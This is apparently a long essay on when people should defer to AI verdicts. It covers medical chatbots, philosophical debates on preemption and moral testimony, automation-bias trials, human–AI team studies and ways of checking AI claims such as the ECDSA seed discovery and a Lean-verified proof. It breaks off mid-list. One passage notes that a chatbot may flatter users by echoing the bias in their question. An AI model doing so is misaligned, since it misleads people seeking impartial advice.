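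Published figures also go out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the time between a model's release and the publication of a medical study of it grew from about 4 months to 18. Randomised trials, usually the most rigorous studies, tested older models than other studies did. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that the typical paper tested models weaker than the best one available at the time. Old results therefore often understate what current models can do, but a new model can still be worse at a particular task.

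Researchers sometimes don't know exactly which version of a model they tested. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, published in September 2026, used a model that its investigators had accessed a year earlier. They couldn't tell which exact version they were using, or whether OpenAI had revised it during the study.

A patient whose chatbot has just changed could test the new version, but that would cost at least $12,000. Even if every answer were right, it would take about 240 checks at $50 each to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below the break-even 1.25%. Until testers publish a new figure, the patient should remember that a fall in reliability from 99% to 98% is enough to make the $50 review worth paying for again.

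## Whether an AI's verdict should replace your own judgement

A patient who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may already suspect that they aren't, perhaps because both leaflets mention drowsiness. An endoscopist may think a patch of bowel looks harmless even though the image reader has drawn a box around it. If the AI is right more often than they are, they have to decide whether to give their own opinion any weight.

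Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is in a much better position than that person to reach the truth in some domain. A pharmacist is an authority on medicines for most patients, but not for other pharmacists. Some definitions also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements, which might exclude AI systems. Lange prefers to define authority by reliability and a superior position, and thinks some AI systems meet that definition.

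### Zagzebski's preemption thesis

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that people should let an authority's verdict replace their own reasons instead of weighing it with them. She called this preemption, and took the idea from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. As Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Zagzebski compares it to stopping at a red light. Drivers who accept the law's authority may know they are in a hurry, but they don't treat that as a reason to drive on. Similarly, a patient who preempts would still remember that both medicines cause drowsiness, but would give this no weight once the chatbot had answered.

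Zagzebski thinks people can treat a source as an authority if they conscientiously judge that believing it is more likely to give them a true belief, or one that survives their own careful reflection, than working things out themselves.

The main alternative is the total evidence view, which treats an authority's verdict as strong evidence to combine with everything else a person knows.

### The track-record argument

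Raz gave the best-known argument for preemption. Suppose someone knows that an authority is right more often than they are, but only gives its answers some extra weight. They will make as few mistakes as the authority where they end up agreeing with it, but as many as they did before where they still overrule it, so they would do better never to overrule it.

For example, suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, an AI answers them correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, we should expect:

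| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 27 | 3 |

The person and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of them (79%). If the person overruled the AI on a random half of their disagreements, they would get 80 questions right on average, instead of the 90 they would get by always accepting its answer. Overruling the AI helps only if the person can tell which disagreements it has got wrong. Someone who correctly overrules it on four questions gains nothing if they also wrongly overrule it on four others.

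Feeling sure is a good reason to overrule the AI only if people who feel that sure are right more often than the AI. Suppose the AI gets 90% of 100 questions right, including 90% of the 40 that a person feels sure about. If the person gets 95% of those 40 right, using their own answers there and the AI's on the rest would give them 92 correct answers. If they get only 80% right, the same policy would give them 86, fewer than the 90 they would get by always deferring to the AI.

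Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predicted whether a light would flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if there is no pattern to find.

Overruling the AI makes even less sense when the person tends to make the same errors. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.3, the AI would be right in 89% of the disagreements, because the person would share more of its mistakes.

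The track-record argument shows which answer to choose, but not how confident to be in it. In the original example, the AI is right 95% of the time when the person agrees with it and 79% of the time when they disagree. Someone who ignored their own opinion would be 90% confident in both cases.

This difference affects whether an answer is worth checking. Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000 and a $50 check catches 80% of errors. The check saves an average of $165 when the person and the AI disagree but only $36 when they agree, so it is worth its $50 cost only when they disagree. A person's opinion can therefore help decide when to check the AI's answer, even if it should never overrule that answer.

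### Corrupt authorities and missing evidence

Lackey argues that Zagzebski's view can make the beliefs of white supremacists or cult members rational. Someone raised in such a group may conscientiously judge that its teachings will survive reflection, because the group has shaped the beliefs they rely on when they reflect. Preemption also seems to leave people unable to reject outrageous claims. If a woman regards her pastor as a moral authority and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, his word is supposed to replace all her evidence that they are not.

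Lackey later added the case of predatory experts, such as an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, preemption seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that people should adopt what an authority believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is telling her. Once he has behaved inappropriately, she has good reason to think he is lying. This reply helps, but the patient may need to use what she knows about medical examinations to recognise that his behaviour is inappropriate, and preemption was supposed to stop her from relying on that kind of knowledge.

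A more ordinary problem is that an authority may lack evidence. For example, a patient may forget to tell a chatbot about their kidney disease. Lange thinks this problem is worse with AI than with human experts, because users who know how accurate a system is may assume it has already considered everything they know.

Critics also object that preemption makes people give up their own reasons without getting others in return. Zagzebski can reply that people keep their reasons but stop weighing them. However, a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis may not know which features of the case led to it, and so may be unable to explain or reconsider it. Lange adds that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt as people do, but this claim is too strong for systems that state how confident they are.

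### Constantin and Grundmann's defence

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defended a more careful version of preemption in 2018. Hexsel discusses a slightly narrower form of it, for laypeople who have good reason to think someone is an expert. When these laypeople learn how confident the expert is in a claim, they have a reason to adopt the same confidence. They should then give no weight to their own evidence from the expert's field, unless they have reason to believe the expert ignored it. They can still use evidence from outside the field. For instance, a patient could consider that the company behind a chatbot takes money from a drug manufacturer, because that isn't a fact about pharmacology.

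To see the argument for this, suppose a chatbot is 95% confident that two medicines are safe together, and the patient has good reason to regard it as an expert. The patient settles on 93% instead, because both medicines cause drowsiness. But the chatbot has almost certainly taken the drowsiness into account, and the patient has reason to think the chatbot is better than they are at judging how much it matters. So the patient has reason to think 93% is less accurate than 95%, which makes it irrational to settle on 93%.

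Lackey replies that people could give their own evidence some weight and still always agree with the authority. Hexsel answers that this might work for believing a claim or not, but that any weight would change the exact probability a person assigns to it. Lackey also suggests deferring except when one is sure that the authority is wrong. Grundmann objects that laypeople are often sure of things that are false, possibly because they know so little about the subject.

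Constantin and Grundmann are right if the AI's stated confidence already reflects whatever led the person to disagree. Answers the AI gives with 90% confidence would then be right 90% of the time, whether or not the person agreed. In the numerical example, these answers were right 95% of the time when the person agreed and 79% when the person disagreed, so the person's opinion contained evidence that the AI's confidence did not reflect.

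Testers could find out which situation people are in by comparing an AI's accuracy on the answers its users accept with its accuracy on the answers they doubt. The difference may be small for patients who know no pharmacology, and is probably larger for endoscopists, who can examine a suspicious patch for themselves.

### Lange's total evidence view

Lange rejects preemption and argues that an AI's output should be one reason among others, though a weighty one. Under his rule, users should defer to the AI unless one of the four conditions described earlier gives them a reason not to.

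A careful preemptionist can accept all four conditions. A system is not an authority outside the area where it is reliable, and evidence of recurring errors is a reason to doubt that it is an authority at all. If two equally good authorities disagree, a person can't replace their own reasons with both verdicts. Constantin and Grundmann already make an exception for evidence that the authority ignored. On both views, the patient with kidney disease should not rely on the chatbot's first answer. Lange suggests that users can give the AI the missing evidence and ask again, which a preemptionist could recommend too.

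The total evidence view and preemption should differ when none of the conditions applies, because only the total evidence view lets people's own reasons affect how confident they are. But under Lange's rule people defer in that case, which is hard to distinguish from preemption. To get the benefit of the total evidence view, the rule would need to require users who still have doubts to be less confident and more willing to have the AI's answer checked.

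Lange argues that the total evidence view also keeps experts in practice, because they have to keep looking for reasons not to defer to the AI. But a careful preemptionist has to look for evidence the AI ignored, so this is not much of an advantage either.

### Whether an accurate AI is an expert

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, argues that accuracy doesn't make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. It concludes that people have no general duty to rely on a system just because it is highly accurate. But a person who has properly made an AI part of their work can form a "hybrid" with it that can be both an expert and an authority.

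The track-record argument doesn't depend on whether an AI counts as an expert. If the AI is right more often than the patient on the question at hand, its answer is the better one to choose, even if it doesn't understand pharmacology. Understanding may still matter, because an AI that had it could be more likely to notice an unusual case. But this is a reason to test the AI on unusual cases, and to trust it more if it does well.

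Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, is more willing to defer to AI systems whose workings nobody can see, because laypeople already defer to specialists whose reasoning they can't follow. Ross thinks people ask for transparency mainly to find out whether a system is trustworthy, so other evidence of trustworthiness could replace transparency.

Ross would allow opaque AI in important decisions only if, among other conditions, no transparent system can do the task equally well and the opaque one cannot be satisfactorily explained in the time available. Society would also need something like the licences and professional bodies that certify human experts. For further evidence, Ross suggests building several models with different designs and training data and checking whether they agree. Today's chatbots often make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence.

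If Ferrario, Facchini and Termine are right, patients should defer to the endoscopist who uses the image reader rather than to the image reader itself. This is good advice only if the endoscopist corrects more of the image reader's mistakes than he or she introduces.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

People sometimes accept a machine's output without checking it as carefully as they could, which is called automation bias. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

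Training in using AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors averaged 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases. The other doctors averaged 85% for reasoning, and their first choice was right in 90.5% of cases.

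If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the doctors still got about 62% of those diagnoses right, so they often rejected or ignored the bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice, so they can't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. Some of the difference may come from the help that right advice gave. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline.

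The same review reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check. This can be rational, since a check that takes more effort is less often worth making. But it means human checking is likely to be weakest on the most difficult questions.

Doctors may behave differently at work, where they see real patients and answer for the results. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's help. They could hardly do better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its assessments, but the result doesn't show how often the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

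### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

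The result depended on which partner was better. When people were more accurate than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people and an AI performed two tasks with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
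| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. People who identified birds could tell which of the AI's answers to reject, while people who could barely recognise a fake review could not. The track-record argument would lead us to expect this.

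AI systems have become more accurate since these experiments. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3, which is no longer a new model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. If their errors were independent, cases where the model was right and a doctor was wrong would be about eight times as common as the reverse. Such a doctor would have to be very selective about when to overrule the model.

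Giving doctors access to a good model may not make them as accurate as the model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4.

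Some of the same researchers then tried a more structured approach. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors a customised version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its conclusions with the doctor's, and pointed out where they disagreed. The AI clearly helped the doctors, who scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they got its opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they got it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it, so there was no sign that the doctors improved on the AI.

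In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people did improve on a language model's decisions. They managed stock with help from a standard algorithm, and scored 0.534 on average when they could also revise the language model's decisions. The better of the two alternatives, people without the language model and the language model without people, scored 0.484.

Combining people's opinions with an AI's can also improve accuracy when nobody has to decide which to trust. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different errors. This supports the total evidence view, since the doctors' opinions contained useful information that the AI's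 did not. But the experiments on pairs suggest that individuals are often bad at combining their own opinions with an AI's. A doctor without a tested way to do this might be more accurate by following Zagzebski's advice.

Combining opinions helps only if their errors differ enough. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, using their stated confidence to choose between them probably can't improve on either one, but it can if the correlation is 0.4.

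### Learning when to overrule an AI

People might become better at overruling an AI if they found out when they were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers Vaccaro and colleagues used, and found that only 10 included experiments in which participants were given the correct answers as they went along.

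When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they also saw the correct answers, the pair did 0.3 standard deviations better, though the true effect could be zero. No experiment had varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Still, it makes sense that people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. Endoscopists get some from pathology reports, but patients who ask chatbots about medicines rarely get any.

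The order in which people and AI give their opinions also matters. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. What the doctor told the AI seems to have influenced it, so its agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. When the AI went first, it could influence the doctors instead, but they still did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who went first.

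A doctor could avoid both problems by writing down a diagnosis and not showing it to the AI until the AI has given its own. If the two differ, the doctor has good reason to order another test, even if the AI is usually right. Similarly, a mathematician who thinks they have a counterexample to a machine-checked theorem has good reason to reread the formal statement, even though the proof itself is almost certainly valid.

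## Understanding and moral questions, where being told may not be enough

A mathematician who accepts a theorem because its proof passed a checking program may have no idea why the theorem is true. The belief is no less likely to be correct, but most mathematicians also want to know why. Some philosophers think a correct answer isn't enough in morality either, and that an adult who takes a moral view on someone else's word has done something wrong, or at least second-best.

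### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats understanding as a set of abilities. To understand why a claim *p* is true, a person must correctly believe both *p* and that some reason *q* explains it. In the right circumstances, they must also be able to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why *p* is true
- explain it in their own words
- conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true
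- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason
- give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*
- find the right explanation for a similar claim

Hills has moral claims in mind, but the list also fits medicine. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that two medicines are safe together because neither affects the enzyme that breaks down the other. The patient can repeat this, so in one sense they know why the medicines are safe. But if a doctor later prescribes a third medicine that blocks one of those enzymes, the patient may not realise that the explanation no longer applies. A pharmacist would, because they can use the same kind of reason in a new case.

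Understanding why something is true is much harder to pass on than the fact itself, even if such understanding is just a kind of knowledge, as some philosophers think. According to Malfatti, most recent work holds that speakers can rarely, if ever, give others understanding by telling them things. Linda Zagzebski, who defends preemption (letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons), agrees that the most a good teacher can do is "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student acquires it.

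### Jäger's objection to preemption

When the philosopher Joseph Bocheński was training as a pilot, his instructor asked him to plan a long flight. Bocheński worked out that he should fly at 9,500 feet. The instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without answering when Bocheński asked why. Bocheński followed him. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, tells the story to show that an authority may not have considered a learner's reasons. Even if the instructor was right, deferring to him taught Bocheński little that would help him plan his next flight.

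Jäger thinks understanding a subject means grasping how its parts fit together, including how strongly each reason counts for or against a claim. Someone who preempts stops basing their belief on their own reasons, and so may never find out which of those reasons were good. For example, a trainee endoscopist might think a patch of bowel is harmless because it is flat, and then see the image reader draw a box around it. If the trainee just accepts the box, they learn that this patch is suspicious, but they have to work out what was wrong with their original reason to learn that some polyps are flat.

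Jäger's alternative is a "Socratic" authority, who helps people organize their own reasons properly and may not know the answer either. Schoolteachers and university professors often work this way. They want students to see where they went wrong and where they were right, rather than replace their own reasons with the teacher's opinion.

Preemption looks especially odd when the learner and the authority agree. If a mathematician has a good proof of a theorem and then hears that a computer has verified it, preemption seems to require them to base their belief on the computer's verdict instead of the proof. Jäger regards this as a step backwards.

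Jäger also doubts that people can do what Zagzebski asks, which is to keep their own reasons in mind while giving them no weight. But students do something like this when they look up an answer at the back of a textbook. They can be certain of the answer and still try to work out why it is right. Knowing the answer can help, because they can tell when their reasoning has gone wrong. So Jäger's argument gives people who want to understand something a reason to keep thinking after they defer, but it doesn't show that deferring makes their belief less rational.

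An AI could also act as a Socratic authority. The trainee could ask it which features of the patch matter, then offer an explanation and have the AI point out the gaps. In *The social fabric of understanding*, Jäger and Malfatti (2020) argue that authorities need a virtue called epistemic empathy to help others understand. A chatbot may not have virtues, but it can adjust an explanation to what a learner has just said, which Bocheński's instructor did not do.

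### The debate about moral testimony

Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague has been signing for overnight patient checks without doing them. No patient has come to harm. The colleague is a friend and exhausted from looking after a sick child. The nurse asks a chatbot whether to report the colleague, and it says yes.

Part of the question is factual. The nurse may want to know what the hospital's rules require or how often missed checks lead to harm, and nobody in this debate objects to taking a reliable source's word on such things. The dispute is about the moral part, such as whether the risk to patients outweighs loyalty to a friend. Hills calls a moral statement given without supporting reasons "pure moral testimony". Pessimists think there is something wrong with believing it, and optimists think it is no worse than other testimony.

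Sarah McGrath, a pessimist, calls the oddness of moral deference a "datum" that theories of morality have to explain. If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to these people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Since it does seem stranger, perhaps there are no such facts. Hills replies that if there were no moral truths or justified moral beliefs, the nurse should make no moral judgement at all, whereas pessimists want the nurse to make up their own mind. The difficulty of identifying moral experts doesn't fully explain the oddness either, because the disagreements that cast doubt on other people's moral judgement also cast doubt on one's own.

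Hills thinks the nurse lacks moral understanding, which matters partly because of its connection with moral worth. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first deserves moral credit. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but isn't responding to what makes the action right. Hills would likewise say that if the nurse reports the colleague only because the chatbot said to, the action may be right but has no moral worth.

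Julia Markovits disagrees with Hills. A doctor's recommendation gives a patient a good reason to take a medicine, and a patient who takes it for that reason has done the right thing for the right reason. A nurse who wants to do right and has good evidence that a moral adviser is reliable seems to be in a similar position. Hills can answer that the doctor, not the patient, has the expertise, and that in the moral case the virtue likewise belongs to the adviser.

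Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) points out that people ask their friends for moral advice all the time. In one example, Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl at school or bullying her. She knows she tends to make excuses for her friends and may overreact if she tries to correct for this, so she asks someone who isn't involved. Reflecting further on the advice could make things worse, because she might talk herself out of it. Other people may also be better at noticing some moral wrongs, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray.

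Sliwa thinks that the cases which make moral deference look bad have something else wrong with them:

- A man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. His ignorance is shocking, but since he is ignorant, he is right to ask.
- A woman becomes a vegetarian because a friend says that eating meat is wrong. Thoughtful people disagree about this, so she might easily have asked someone who would have said the opposite.
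- A woman asks her mother to make her difficult decisions so that she can blame her mother if they go badly.

All of these problems also arise outside morality. For instance, if experts disagree about whether a painting is a real Monet, its owner can't settle the question by asking one of them.

### Whether the nurse should believe the chatbot

The pessimists' complaint is mainly about the nurse's character and how much credit the nurse deserves. The patients would be no less safe if the nurse had reported the colleague on somebody else's word. Hills argues that understanding is a legitimate aim of belief, so it can be rational to pass up knowledge in order to reach one's own judgement. But she accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do better to do as they are told. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that knowledge without understanding may be less than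 ideal, but that this is no reason to disregard a reliable source.

The optimists have the stronger argument if the source is reliable, but it is hard to find out whether a chatbot is reliable on moral questions. Testers can check its answers about medicines against a reference work, but there are no agreed correct answers for conflicts between loyalty and safety. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that good answers in moral scenarios don't show that a model has moral understanding. A model without moral understanding could still be reliable, but the nurse would need other evidence of its reliability.

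A model's intelligence isn't good evidence that its moral judgment is sound. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, say that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but largely because developers have trained them to. Someone who trusts a model's moral judgment because it is intelligent could be badly misled by an intelligent model that never had this training.

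Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, cite work in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. These ratings show that people liked the advice, but they don't show that it was right, and people might have liked it because it agreed with them. Susan asked someone outside her group of friends so that her own bias wouldn't affect the answer, but a chatbot that flatters its users may pick up the nurse's bias from how the question is worded.

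The nurse can avoid much of this problem by asking for reasons. The chatbot might say that a patient who gets worse overnight could go unnoticed, that false records mislead the next shift, and that the colleague may need help with the child more than punishment. The nurse can judge these reasons without trusting the chatbot, which a patient can't do with a chatbot's claims about enzymes. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when speaker and hearer cooperate and the hearer doesn't just defer. Hills approves of taking advice in this way, as long as the nurse sees why the colleague should be reported and acts for that reason.

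People may not pay much attention to the reasons, though. Landes and colleagues ran three studies using everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, but the same advice persuaded them equally well whether they thought it came from a philosopher or a language model. In the second, participants talked to a model set up to give either good or irrelevant advice, which did not affect how persuasive its later advice was. In the third, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

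Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice if it seems good enough. But people who were deferring to the model might be expected to care whether it had just produced nonsense. The dilemmas were also familiar, so participants who got no reasons may have thought of good ones themselves. Still, the studies suggest that a chatbot's explanation can make little difference to whether people accept its moral advice. The nurse could guard against this by writing down the reasons on each side before asking for a verdict.

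### Control over one's own beliefs

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, is concerned with how much control people have over forming and revising their beliefs. His example is Claire, a white woman whose racist upbringing taught her that white people are superior. She has since learned that no scientific evidence supports this, and she wants to stop believing it. Coeckelbergh describes three ways in which AI, especially on social media, could make this harder:

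- Racist campaigners could use it to target her with propaganda.
- Algorithms could show her mostly people who share her old belief, without anyone intending this.
- AI could give her statistics that link skin colour with success in her society, which she might mistake for evidence that one causes the other.

Claire would still be free to change her mind. Coeckelbergh compares her situation to a supermarket that puts certain products where shoppers will notice them. Shoppers don't have to buy these products, but choosing others takes more effort. Likewise, Claire would find it easier to keep the racist belief than to give it up.

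Part of this objection is about rational belief, since Claire would be seeing a biased selection of the evidence and drawing a bad inference from it. The rest is about freedom and responsibility. If a company secretly used the same methods to give Claire true beliefs, her beliefs would be more accurate, but she would have no more control over them. The objection doesn't apply to all deference, because a patient still has this kind of control if they chose to rely on a chatbot for questions about medicines, know why, and could stop.

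AI can also make it easier for people to change their minds. Landes and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect had not significantly changed two months later. Claire could ask a chatbot to explain why a correlation between skin colour and success doesn't support her old belief. But a racist campaigner could also use a persuasive chatbot, so Claire would have more control only if she could judge the explanation herself.

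### Illusions of understanding in science

Scientists may think they understand something when they have only got an answer from an AI. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that science could enter a phase in which "we produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth:** scientists think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. For example, a model might predict which patients will respond to a drug by using something that merely goes along with the cause, but the researchers might think they have found the cause.
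- **Exploratory breadth:** scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing.
- **Objectivity:** scientists think an AI has no point of view, or represents everyone's, when it reflects its training data and the choices of its developers.

The first illusion has the most direct evidence. In experiments that Messeri and Crockett review, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said that they understood it better themselves, though nobody had explained it to them. People who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. The other two illusions are mainly predictions about whole fields that come to depend on the same tools. Those fields would be more likely to miss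 errors and new ideas, even if each scientist had good reason to use the tools.

Messeri and Crockett argue that better models won't solve the problem. This is plausible for the illusion of depth, because the false belief is about one's own understanding. A biologist who is right to believe an AI's prediction can still be wrong to think they understand it. An AI that never made mistakes could produce this illusion as easily as one that often did, and perhaps more easily, because there would be no errors to expose it.

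The biologist can ask the AI to explain its prediction, and a good explanation may help them understand it. But Messeri and Crockett note that some kinds of explanation, such as simple and quantitative ones, tend to make people feel they understand whether or not they do. Hills's list is a better test than this feeling. Without the AI, the biologist could try to explain the result to a colleague and predict the outcome of a new experiment. A mathematician who has read an AI's explanation of a proof could change one of the theorem's assumptions and try to work out, without help, where the proof breaks down.

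## What it takes to check an AI's claim

People can often check an answer that they don't understand and could never have found themselves. The difficulty depends largely on what the AI supplies with the answer, such as a source or a proof.

### Six ways to check

| Way of checking | What people have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the work | Solve the problem again without looking at the AI's answer | Takes as much skill as the original task |
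| Check a proof or certificate | Run a routine test on something the AI supplies | Most claims don't come with one |
| Test a prediction | Wait, or run an experiment, and see what happens | Can be slow or dangerous |
| Trace the sources | Read what the AI cites and judge whether it supports the claim | Usually ends with someone else's word |
| Sample | Check a random selection of answers thoroughly | Leaves any single unchecked answer in doubt |
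| Have another AI look for faults | Judge the faults it reports | The second AI may miss what the first one missed |

When an AI image reader draws a box around a growth in the bowel, it predicts that the growth is a polyp. An endoscopist can test that prediction by sending the growth to a pathologist. To find polyps that the AI missed, someone has to sample the stretches of bowel where no box appeared.

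Developers can make some of these checks easier. Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to be falsifiable, and want technical systems that record where information came from. Such records would help a patient find the leaflet behind a chatbot's answer.

### Why finding an answer can be harder than checking it

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,633. If they try dividing by the prime numbers in order, they will find the first that divides it exactly, 89, on the 24th division. Someone who already has the answer, 89 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. Doubling the number of digits makes the multiplication about four times as long, but roughly squares the number of divisions that might be needed. Computer scientists call the pair of factors a certificate, because it lets anyone confirm the answer by a routine procedure.

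Confirming that something doesn't exist is usually harder than confirming that it does. One well-documented reaction can show that two medicines interact, but no single case can show that they don't. The chatbot's answer to the patient, that the combination was safe, is therefore the harder kind of claim to confirm.

In October 2026 an AI solved an old puzzle in cryptography, and its answer was easy to check. Elliptic-curve signatures let a computer confirm who sent a message. The US standard for them, adopted in 2000, includes a small set of curves, each derived from an arbitrary-looking number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected the agency had tried seeds until it found a curve it secretly knew how to break.

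According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best explanation people had for the curves' seeds came from Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA and remembered making them from a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateurs tried to guess the exact words, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. In under half an hour, Anthropic's model Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator, which someone had started from the computer's clock.

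Valsorda wrote his own program to test this and describes it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The program starts the generator with a number such as 871,696,354, which is how computers record 1:52 a.m. UTC on 16 August 1997. It then splits the output into 20-byte pieces and tries each one as a seed. The 1,842nd piece is the published seed of P-256, one of the curves in the standard.

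Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even with 10,000 pieces of output for each second, the chance of matching a given 20-byte seed by luck is less than one in 10³⁶. Valsorda could therefore rule out coincidence without trusting Anthropic or knowing how Claude had searched. The search was also fairly small, but people had been guessing jokes, and nobody had thought of the right clock times.

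The match shows where the seeds came from, but showing that the curves are safe takes a further argument. One proposed way of planting a weakness would have needed a choice of about 2⁷⁰ (roughly 10²¹) possible seeds. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 2³⁰ choices (about a billion), even if it could have picked any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 suitable seeds. A reader needs to know some cryptography to judge this argument. Valsorda can't explain why the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published.

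### How people checked the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and gives another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other input that gives zero has a real part of ½. If this is true, it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

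On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and came without a readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct, though nobody could have read it by then.

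The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this, based on questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before:

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had tried it.
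3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared the two.
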